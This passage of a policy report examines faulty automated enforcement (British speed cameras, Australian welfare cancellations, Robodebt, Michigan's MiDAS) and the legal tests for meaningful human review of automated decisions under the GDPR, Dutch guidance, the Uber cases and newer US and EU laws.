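For phone and seat belt offences, the photograph is the evidence, so a careful reviewer can often correct the machine's mistakes. Checking the photograph may not reveal an error that lies elsewhere, as in the British HADECS3X case.

HADECS3X cameras enforce variable speed limits in England, mostly on smart motorways, where overhead signs change the limit according to traffic. National Highways, the state-owned company that runs England's main roads, began upgrading the cameras in 2019. From then on, the limit enforced by the camera sometimes differed briefly from the limit on the sign. Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* reports a delay of around ten seconds.

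Suppose a car passes a camera at 58 mph just after the speed limit sign has dropped from 60 to 50. Drivers are supposed to have a few seconds to slow down, but the camera records this one as speeding immediately. Or suppose the sign has gone up from 50 to 60 and the driver has seen it, but the camera is still using 50. In both cases the radar reads 58 correctly and the plate belongs to the right car, so an officer would see an ordinary speeding case.

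#### How many drivers

The transport minister Simon Lightwood told parliament in a statement, *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, that the fault occurred about 2,650 times between 2021 and 2025. The affected cameras recorded some six million activations in that time, so roughly one in 2,260 was wrong. Ministers did not say exactly how many drivers were wrongly fined. Not every activation led to enforcement, and another minister, Lord Hendy, told the House of Lords that the number of drivers affected was "considerably lower" than 2,650 (Hansard, 2026). National Highways was still checking the years before 2021.

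The terms of reference for the *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) put the number of cameras at 154, on a tenth of England's main road network. The known errors average about 17 per camera over more than four years, and 22 police forces handled the cases, so even an officer who remembered earlier cases well would have had no pattern to notice.

The few people affected could suffer considerable harm. Because Britain punishes the driver, a speeding offence brings points as well as a fine, and a driver with enough points loses their licence. In the same debate, Lord Young of Cookham asked about people who had lost their licences and then their jobs. The government promised to refund fines, remove points and correct wrongful prosecutions, and Lord Hendy said that drivers with evidence of other costs could contact National Highways.

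#### How it came to light

Auto Express reports that Avon and Somerset Police raised a single case with National Highways in January 2025, and that the company at first thought the fault affected one place on the M5. Lightwood traces the discovery to a driver who challenged an offence there. Nobody found the fault by checking photographs. GB News' *Major speed camera error could lead to £2,500 payouts* adds that some drivers used dashcam footage to show that they had kept to the limit on the sign. The footage showed what the sign displayed at that moment, which was missing from the police file.

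National Highways told the transport department about the fault in September and identified it as a national problem in October. On 17 October 2025 it had the supplier stop sending variable-speed data to the police. The public learned of the fault two months later. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) quotes at length from the independent review, which blamed the delay partly on "incorrect assumptions about the cause and scale" and on limited use of data. Ames, a persistent critic of the company, cites a Daily Mail report that the review found ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem.

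The National Police Chiefs' Council told the forces involved to cancel pending prosecutions whether or not the fault had affected them. Tens of thousands of people had their speed awareness courses cancelled, and the police dropped thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions. Most of these drivers had probably been speeding. The police can't use the photographs to defend sound cases when an error doesn't show in the individual file.

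#### The end of the approval

By December 2025 the Home Office had agreed a solution, which Highways Magazine described as a data check. Such a check would presumably compare the time of each activation with the record of when the sign changed, a tedious task for an officer that a program could do easily. In October 2026 ministers still could not say when the solution would be in place, which Ames (2026) complained about in *Speed camera go-slow continues*.

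Further testing then revealed a second possible fault from the same 2019 upgrade, in how the cameras activate in certain circumstances. On 17 November 2026, the roads minister, Justin Madders, announced that the Home Office would revoke the cameras' type approval, the official certification that a model of device is fit to produce evidence. National Highways is ending its arrangement with the supplier, Verra Mobility, to use the cameras for enforcement. All 154 cameras are now off, according to Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*.

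### What a photograph can't reveal

The British cameras had regular technical checks. Greater Manchester Police state that HADECS3X cameras are calibrated every twelve months, and Avon and Somerset Police's *M4/M5 Smart HADECS3X Speed* lists certificates from the years when the fault was active. There is no reason to think the certificates were false. Calibration, such as the one Sensys Gatso carried out on its own camera, tests whether a device measures speed correctly, and these devices apparently did. Lord Hendy attributed the problem to the interaction of two systems, and testing the camera alone can't reveal a delay between the camera and a sign.

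Errors can be separated by what a reviewer would need to find them. Visible errors, such as a misread plate, an empty seat or a vape that the software took for a phone, can be found from the photograph and the register alone. A careless reviewer may still miss them, but a better reviewer or more time would help. Invisible errors come from faults such as a drifting clock, a badly calibrated radar or a late signal from a road sign. Even an excellent reviewer will approve those fines, because the file is consistent and the mistake is in how the system produced it.

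Which errors an officer can catch depends partly on what the file contains. Two photographs taken half a second apart can reveal a gross radar error that would not be visible in a single photograph with a printed speed. If the HADECS3X file had included an independent record of the sign's changes, an officer could have spotted the problem in the first case. Authorities can make human review more useful by including such evidence, although it would usually be cheaper to have software compare the records and send only the conflicts to an officer.

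Testing and administrative errors can also invalidate camera fines, even when the measurement is accurate. In November 2026 the police in South Australia had to withdraw more than 8,000 speeding fines, worth A$4.7 million, because of an error in how they tested their mobile cameras, according to Cedar News' *SA Police forced to tear-up more than 8000 Speeding Fines* (2026). A faulty test leaves the authority unable to prove that its cameras measured correctly, even if they did. In Greece, thousands of camera fines were invalidated the same month because the responsible services hadn't completed an administrative step, and some drivers had already paid, as Focus FM's *Φιάσκο με τις κάμερες* (2026) reports. An officer checking the pictures could not have seen that the paperwork was incomplete.

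Invisible errors also tend to come in batches, since every fine from the same device shares the defect. Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*, reports that faults in two fixed cameras in Ireland invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences. Checking those offences one at a time would have been a poor way to find the faults. An authority has a better chance if it tests the whole chain under real conditions, watches for sudden changes in the number of fines from each camera, and treats a driver's complaint as possible evidence about every other fine from the same device. A simple count would have picked up the jump in Dutch fines for wrongly coded *woonerf* zones before most of the letters went out. The British errors were too rare to show up in a count, and the complaint from the M5 was the best evidence available.

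## Automatic benefit cuts and debts

Welfare agencies use software to cut benefits as a penalty and to reclaim money they believe they overpaid. Several of these systems have harmed large numbers of people. The British speed-camera fault occurred when two devices accidentally fell out of sync. Most of the welfare systems worked as intended, but their designers had built in a rule that differed from the law. The people affected also had more to lose than a driver fined €90, because many had little else to live on.

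### How Australian job seekers lose a payment

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is an unusually well-documented recent case. Since July 2018 it has penalised people on unemployment and some other benefits who don't meet their "mutual obligations", such as applying for a minimum number of jobs or attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework, and Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, decides on the heavier penalties. Over two thirds of job seekers report to a private employment services provider. The government pays these providers to help people find work, and they also record when people fail to meet their obligations.

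The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how a job seeker reaches the Penalty Zone. If she misses an appointment and her provider finds that she had no valid reason, the provider records a demerit, which moves her from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone. After three demerits, the provider interviews her to check whether her obligations are realistic. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. She enters the Penalty Zone if it finds her capable of meeting her obligations; otherwise, her demerits go back to zero.

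In the Penalty Zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs her one week's payment and the second costs two. On the third, she loses the payment altogether, gets nothing for four weeks and has to apply again. She can leave the zone by meeting all her obligations for three months. The usual unemployment payment in 2025 was between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, while researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978.

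A job seeker can also have her payment suspended until she gets back in touch with the provider or gives a valid reason. Suspensions are far more common than penalties. In 2023–24, providers suspended payments 1.37 million times, affecting 734,220 people, of whom 6,895 also received a financial penalty, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

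### From "must" to "may"

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act used to require Services Australia to reduce or cancel a person's payment if they were in the Penalty Zone, had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 replaced "must" with "may", which gave the agency discretion at this last step.

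The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. That person may have no reasonable excuse, yet taking away four weeks of income would be disproportionate. Officials therefore had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether a cut was the right response.

The software provided only for the first decision. An official investigated the failure and recorded whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the system cancelled the payment at once. The official could not record that the person had no excuse but should keep the money. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials didn't consider this possibility themselves. The deeming clause in section 6A couldn't remedy this omission.

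Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia unlawfully cancelled payments 985 times, affecting 964 people. An official had reviewed every case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that officials investigated 18,170 alleged failures in the Penalty Zone in that period and rejected 27% of them, often because the job seeker had been ill or had confused the time or place of an appointment. Their review affected whether a job seeker was excused, but not the decision to cancel, because nobody had given them that decision to make.

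#### How the agencies missed the change

DEWR had asked for the amendment, but thought the new wording would only support existing practice. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, DEWR's policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the consequences of the new wording and did not consider how it would affect automated cancellations.

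Services Australia came close to finding the problem. In April 2021 it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting with DEWR as "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR repeated that processes would stay the same, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. DEWR had some basis for its view, since the explanatory memorandum also stated that the bill was not intended to change processes. But parliament had enacted a broad discretion, and an official's belief about the bill's purpose can't override its wording.

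Later checks couldn't reveal the mistake either. DEWR tested whether its software followed the department's business rules, and nobody had updated those rules. Services Australia checked whether sampled decisions had a legal basis, but it shared DEWR's assumption that automatic cancellation was lawful. An authority has to compare the code with the statute itself to find this kind of error.

#### Ten months from warning to pause

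External lawyers advising DEWR on another matter noticed the problem in September 2023. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations under section 42AF(2) on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether the department should have acted immediately in September, but concluded that by March the department knew enough to act. By waiting, the department had left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

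Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after the secretary, who heads the department, had decided to pause cancellations. Their payments were cancelled under a different provision, section 42AM, which covers people who don't get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. The department paused those cancellations on 24 September 2024. It didn't make a public statement about the July pause until late November. In February 2025 Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure could lead to cancellation.

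The missing discretion was one of several faults. Two programming errors kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long. Fixing them introduced a third, which led to 99 wrongful penalties against 73 people. A fourth error put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before anyone had finished assessing whether they could meet their obligations. Because of a fifth, the software counted the four weeks under section 42AM from the wrong notice, which gave people two days less than the law allowed. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system in 2025 and could give no assurance about the integrity of its decisions.

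#### Decisions made before the official's

The Ombudsman's first report covered the legality of the cancellations, and the second covered the fairness of the earlier decisions that led to them. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment services. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

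Providers often seem to have recorded failures or set obligations without knowing enough about the person. When Services Australia assessed 3,820 job seekers between July and September 2024, it found that 51% were not capable of meeting the obligations in their plans. In 60% of those cases, the main reason was information the job seeker had only just disclosed. This suggests that officials can learn important facts by talking to people, but it also means that the outcome depended heavily on how well job seekers could explain their circumstances to a stranger. The Commonwealth Ombudsman saw the same thing in recorded interviews.

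Services Australia's letters made the cancellations hard to challenge. Using a template, the agency told people that they had no reasonable excuse but not why the official had rejected the one they gave. It mentioned the right to a review in small print at the end. People could challenge the cancellation itself but not the capability assessment that had put them in the Penalty Zone, and Services Australia did not review the five demerits that preceded that assessment.

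#### Compensation

DEWR decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an official had exercised the discretion lawfully. It reviewed all 985 cancellations and found enough in its own records to recommend compensation for 603 people. It invited the other 361 to send more information. Only 54 did, and 37 of them qualified. The department then reviewed its records again and found 11 more people who qualified. By 1 December 2025, it had recommended payments to 651 people, and 604 had received a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445 each.

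These figures are some of the best available evidence that the lack of a human decision affected outcomes. If DEWR applied its own test, about two thirds of those affected would have kept their money had someone considered whether to cancel it. The true share could be lower, because the department was reviewing its own unlawful decisions in 2025 and may have been more generous than an official would have been in 2023. It could also be higher, because about 300 people never replied to the invitation, and most of those who did reply qualified.

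The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this approach unfair. To correct the agencies' error, people had to find evidence about events up to three years earlier, and they had to file a separate claim for further losses such as loans or late fees. By December 2025, nobody had filed such a claim. The department defended the approach by saying that the compensation scheme requires it to assess each person's actual loss.

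#### The position in December 2026

The 964 people may be a small part of the total. Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. It repeated this figure in a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026). The estimate is an advocacy group's own analysis, not an official count. But according to the same statement, section 42AM was used far more than section 42AF(2), with more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause.

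In March 2025 DEWR also paused benefit reductions and cancellations for people who had lost a job through their own behaviour. That December, DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) announced funding for human decision-makers to consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before any cut. The department also promised to remove automated decisions "where required by law".

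Two of the paused measures returned on 26 October 2026. The department can again cancel payments under section 42AM and suspend the payments of people who refuse suitable work. DEWR expects the other paused provisions, including section 42AF(2), to resume in early 2027. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, its secretary, Duggan (2026), made their return conditional on safeguards that include human involvement. For the two measures that have resumed, he referred to software changes, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards.

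Critics doubt that this is enough. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) argues in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* that the resumed rules allow cancellation without human oversight, and Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, also describes the penalties as automated. Software can apply the four-week count reliably if the department has corrected it, but it can't determine whether someone failed to get in touch because they were in hospital.

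In October 2026, the department began inviting people in batches to claim compensation. People without an invitation can also apply. The department has still not adopted the Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for automated employment services that parliament required in the 2022 act that changed "must" to "may". A consultation on a draft closed in September 2026.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, began with trials in 2015 and ran until 2019. It mostly created debts rather than sanctions, although the welfare agency added a 10% penalty to some of the debts.

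Benefit claimants had to report their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office usually held income figures for much longer periods. The software spread those figures evenly across the fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Dividing the annual figure by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The average is accurate only for people whose income hardly varies, and people who move in and out of work are the least likely to be among them.

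Officials had previously used averages to help decide whom to investigate. Under Robodebt, the agency asked the person to explain the discrepancy. If the person didn't produce payslips or bank statements, which could be years old, the agency used the average to calculate a debt. It no longer had to find out what people had earned, so it could issue far more debts than its staff could have investigated.

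In November 2019, after the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid because an average could not establish that she owed it. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the same court approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of refunds. It found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

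The royal commission on Robodebt, quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, reported in July 2023 that removing "the human element" was a key factor in the harm. That is persuasive, but a human check would have helped only if the official had asked for evidence of actual fortnightly earnings. An official who accepted average income as proof would have produced the same debts more slowly.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

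The US state of Michigan went further and let software accuse people of fraud. In October 2013, its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which checked claims against employers' records for discrepancies. In some cases it spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt later did with longer periods.

MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information, and gave them ten days to reply. Many had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked the online account where the agency left its messages. If claimants did not reply, the software could find them guilty of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, on top of repayment and interest, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

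The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, with these results:

| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The most often quoted error rate, 93%, comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 automated findings. Fuller data show that about 34,000 people were wrongly accused by the software alone, and about 10,000 more in findings with human involvement.

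The error rate was roughly half as high where a person took part, but this doesn't prove that human involvement caused the difference. The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random. Staff may have dealt more often with claimants who had replied, or with cases where the evidence was stronger from the start. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a proper investigation to a brief look at the screen. The findings were still unreliable when a person took part, since more than four in ten were wrong.

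The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone in 2015 and settled a federal lawsuit over the practice in 2017. Grant Bauserman and other claimants also sued the agency in state court for taking their money without a fair procedure. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they had not sued too late, and in 2022 that they could claim damages for a breach of the state constitution. The state then settled for $20 million.

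### Food aid and outstanding warrants

Another Michigan department used a simpler program to disqualify people from food aid. Federal law excludes anyone who is "fleeing to avoid prosecution" for a serious crime. The department compared its list of recipients with a police database of outstanding warrants and automatically disqualified everyone who matched, more than 19,000 people.

A warrant shows that the police want to arrest someone, but not that the person knows about it, let alone that they are fleeing. The match could also be wrong. Walter Barry lost his food aid over warrants issued because someone else had used his identity.

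In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the automatic disqualifications broke federal law because the state had to establish that a person was actually fleeing, and a warrant alone was not enough. The court also found that the notices breached the constitutional right to a fair procedure because they left out information people needed to contest the decision. Correcting the names in the database would have helped Barry, but not the recipients who did have a warrant and were living openly at the address where the state sent their mail.

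### Wrong sanctions in Sweden

Sweden's public employment service had a similar failure. Job seekers there have to report regularly on what they have done to find work. Those who don't can receive a warning, and they lose benefits if they repeatedly fail to report. The service automated some of these decisions and discovered in 2018 that its software was getting them wrong.

AlgorithmWatch, a research organisation in Berlin, reported in February 2019 that 10 to 15% of the automated decisions were probably incorrect and that up to 70,000 people might have been affected. The service went back to making the decisions by hand. Sweden's general permission to automate, which requires no test phase, offered little protection against a faulty program. Sanctions for late reports are harder to automate than they seem because they also depend on the person's earlier failures and excuses.

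### Legal conditions that software replaces with data

In the American and Australian cases, the designers replaced a condition that was hard to establish with one the agency could check in its records.

| System | What the law required | What the agency acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted Compliance Framework | No reasonable excuse, and a decision that a cut was appropriate | A record that there was no reasonable excuse |
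| Robodebt | Evidence of earnings in each fortnight | Average earnings |
| MiDAS | An intentional false statement | A discrepancy, often with no reply to a questionnaire |
| *Barry v. Lyon* | Flight from prosecution | An outstanding warrant |

The substitutes have some value as evidence. A discrepancy in income is a good reason to ask questions, and someone with a warrant is more likely to be a fugitive than someone without one. But the agency acts unlawfully when it treats this evidence as proof. Testers can easily overlook the problem because the program does what its specification requires.

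Once the agency has acted on the substitute, the person has to prove that the real condition isn't met. There is a case for asking claimants for evidence, since they know where they worked and may still have the payslips. Under Australian law, a job seeker is already expected to satisfy the agency that an excuse is reasonable. But asking for evidence is different from treating silence as an admission. People fail to answer letters because they have moved, can't read them or are ill, none of which makes fraud more likely. Even when DEWR had admitted fault and was offering compensation, only 54 of 361 people replied.

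The cut can also take effect before the agency hears the person's side. In Australia's Penalty Zone, software suspends the payment as soon as the provider reports a failure, whereas people in the other zones first get five business days to respond. Since Services Australia rejected 27% of the alleged failures it investigated, thousands of those suspensions probably affected people who had a good excuse. Losing the money makes it harder to pay for the phone call or trip to an appointment that is often needed to get the payment back.

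The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended reviewing the immediate suspension and ideally giving people in the Penalty Zone the same five days. Services Australia replied that this was DEWR's decision. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it. The Antipoverty Centre pointed out in October 2026 that suspensions for missed obligations had continued while the cancellations were paused.

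## What the law counts as real human review

Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome, and does so when the case calls for it. It is nominal when the reviewer approves proposed decisions but has no real opportunity, ability or authority to change the outcome, or never uses it. Australian officials reviewed all 985 of the payment cancellations that turned out to be unlawful, but their review was nominal on one question, because they had no way to let a job seeker without an excuse keep the money.

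In the European Union, whether a sanction is lawful can depend on whether the human review was real, because Article 22 of the GDPR applies if the review is only nominal. The GDPR doesn't explain how much human involvement is enough, and the Court of Justice barely addressed the question in SCHUFA, so the tests have come from regulators, national courts and newer laws.

### More than a token gesture

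The European data protection authorities issued joint guidelines on automated decisions in 2017 and revised them in 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data.

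The information needed to spot a wrong decision and the power to stop it can easily belong to different people. A trainee may notice that a benefit cut is wrong but need a manager's permission to stop it. The manager can stop it, but may see only a list of names and scores.

The guidelines also treat a decision as solely automated when an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Organisations should use their data protection impact assessment, which analyses a system's risks, to record how far people are involved in decisions and at what stage. A regulator can then compare this record with what staff actually do.

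### The Dutch guidance

In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published more detailed guidance on the reviewers, the technology, the work process and the organisation's governance. In the announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the AP stresses that human intervention must not be merely symbolic. In the consultation draft from March, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the AP uses examples to explain the thinking behind the guidance and cautions that the document is not a checklist.

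The draft first says that reviewers should be able to consider facts the software left out, and sometimes to contact the person concerned. In one example, software flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues, but a reviewer sees that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. Software might also treat a misplaced comma in an amount as a sign of fraud, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person has a protected address. If reviewers cannot take such facts into account, the decision may still count as solely automated.

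Reviewers also need to understand the output. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers meaningful review fairly easy to organise for fixed rules and harder for learned models. In its example, an assessor interviews a job applicant and finds that they lack leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the applicant a 9 for leadership based on the writing style of their cover letter. The assessor may begin to doubt their judgment because it is harder to express than a number. A welfare official who believes a claimant's explanation could have similar doubts if the claimant has a high fraud score.

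Formal authority is not enough if the organisation discourages people from using it. In another of the draft's examples, a firm that assesses insurance claims tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes a case from a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's institutions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Advisers could formally change the category, but heavy workloads, too little training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often prevented them from intervening effectively.

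Time matters for the same reason. An official who reviews 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough to compare a photograph with a vehicle register, but not to read a claimant's letter and three months of bank statements. Under the draft, whoever designs the review should also consider the order in which a screen presents information and the effect of routine.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens doesn't assume that more human discretion is always better, because reviewers have their own biases and requests for further information can burden the people who receive them. It also warns that a well-designed review can distract from a larger problem, such as a decision that is unethical whether a person or a machine makes it.

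### Selection tools at the Dutch tax administration

These standards are difficult to apply to a large authority such as the Dutch tax administration, which uses software to select tax returns and taxpayers for closer checks. In October 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that an authority may do this without specific legislation if it meets certain conditions. Among other things, it must have examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination, and the selection must not significantly affect anyone before meaningful human review has taken place.

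The authority then asked the tax administration what it did in practice. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025 (2025-007107)* (2025), the annexes to a letter about the results, counts more than 100 selection tools in use, the oldest from the mid-1990s. The tax administration reported human intervention for over three quarters of them and none for almost 15%. It didn't know whether there was human intervention for a small number.

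The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did not accept the reported human intervention as proof of meaningful review, and told the tax administration to assess whether the intervention was meaningful. Where no human was involved, the tax administration had to find out whether the software was making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. If it wasn't, Article 22 didn't require a human. The European guidelines recommend recording the human role in the impact assessment, but fewer than 10% of the tools belonged to a process with a completed one.

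The regulator asked for a plan by 1 December 2025. In its response, the tax administration (Belastingdienst) listed three serious concerns raised by the regulator. One was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax administration had not yet been able to demonstrate it. These two failures are much the same to the regulator, because the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies. The difference matters a great deal to a taxpayer, however, since an official may have examined the return carefully without leaving a record.

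### What Uber's reviewers did

The best-known court case on nominal human review concerns a private sanction. Uber had permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers asked for information about the decisions, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to determine whether software alone had made those decisions.

Uber described a process that sounds adequate. According to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the case, software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings.

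The court was not persuaded in three of the four cases. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Kraków and that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after the first warning and temporary block, then used that conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent.

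The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account. The court considered it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened.

The court put the burden of explaining the review on Uber, which is reasonable, because a driver can't know what two employees in another country looked at. An internal protocol wasn't enough without evidence that people followed it. A public authority that relies on its manual to show that officials check fraud flags could fail for the same reason.

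The interview's importance is more debatable. It proves that someone spoke to the driver, but not that the interviewer was willing or able to keep the account open. An official can also review some decisions properly without contacting anyone, such as by checking whether a speeding photograph shows the right car. An interview is better evidence of meaningful review when the decision depends on intent or an excuse, as fraud decisions do.

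The finding also determined which drivers were entitled to information about the logic of the decisions. The court limited this right to solely automated decisions, so three drivers had it and the fourth did not. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a note on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) argued that people should have this right whenever an algorithm plays a crucial part, even if a human makes the final decision. Under the court's narrower reading, a driver may need information about the software to show that a human review was nominal, but is entitled to that information only if the review was nominal.

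The drivers won, but in October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied with the order in the case of two of them, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an announcement by the drivers' union, ADCU.

### The fine of August 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for decisions about drivers in Europe between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. It reached the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

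According to the European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers whom it flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. The Dutch regulator found that this breached the prohibition on solely automated decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. It also found that Uber had since stopped the violations.

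Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. A detour can have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road, and a human reviewer could have asked the driver about it before blocking the account.

Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that people reviewed those cases before any permanent deactivation, and that it had never automated such a deactivation. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure doesn't include temporary suspensions. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*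 (2026) also quotes the company as saying that the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago".

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

The fine and the 2023 judgment address different failures. In 2023, employees had taken part, and the court considered whether their work counted as human review. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French data protection authority's summary of the later case, refers to "the complete absence of human intervention". The fine therefore bears on when a review has to happen, but doesn't clarify how good it has to be. The regulator treated a temporary block as a separate decision, so a human review that takes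 place after the block but before permanent deactivation is too late for the block. If the courts agree, the ruling would also count against European welfare agencies that suspend payments automatically.

### Definitions in newer laws

Several recent laws define human review more explicitly. Their wording is similar, but they cover very different organisations.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses a "no meaningful human involvement" test, and anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision. The Act doesn't explain how to weigh profiling, but presumably an official who relies on a score has to contribute more than one who relies on a date. The provisions have applied since February 2026 to public authorities as well as companies, and the Act contains a parallel definition for the police and other law enforcement bodies, so it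 can cover benefit cuts, tax penalties and speeding cases. Ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation, which could make the test clearer or weaker.

California's privacy regulations are more precise. They apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

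- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

These rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include suspending or dismissing workers, so the rules could cover a driver in California whose account has been deactivated. They don't cover state agencies, so a person whose benefit or driving licence is at stake can't rely on them.

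New York's LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, required continuing "meaningful human review" when state agencies used automated systems for matters such as public assistance. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, deny or change a decision. An amendment in early 2025 narrowed the law and shifted its focus to the disclosure of employment software and an inventory of the state's AI systems. The original definition is useful for comparison, but it gives benefit claimants much less protection than its wording suggests.

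#### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 would have governed the Uber cases directly if it had existed at the time. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, or any decision that causes equivalent harm. This is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, since the worker's consent or contract can't justify leaving the decision to software.

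The directive also requires that the people who oversee the software have the competence, training and authority to override its decisions, and it prohibits the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. The other definitions don't address the problem that an employee with formal authority has a good reason not to use it if they expect a poor appraisal for rejecting too many proposals.

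Article 11 gives workers a written statement of reasons when the platform restricts, suspends or terminates their account, and lets them request a review, to which the platform must reply within two weeks. The directive covers digital labour platforms, so it doesn't help people penalised by a tax office or municipality. It is odd that EU law now plainly guarantees a suspended driver a human decision, while a person on unemployment benefit has to argue about whether a decision was "solely" automated.

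### Human oversight under the AI Act

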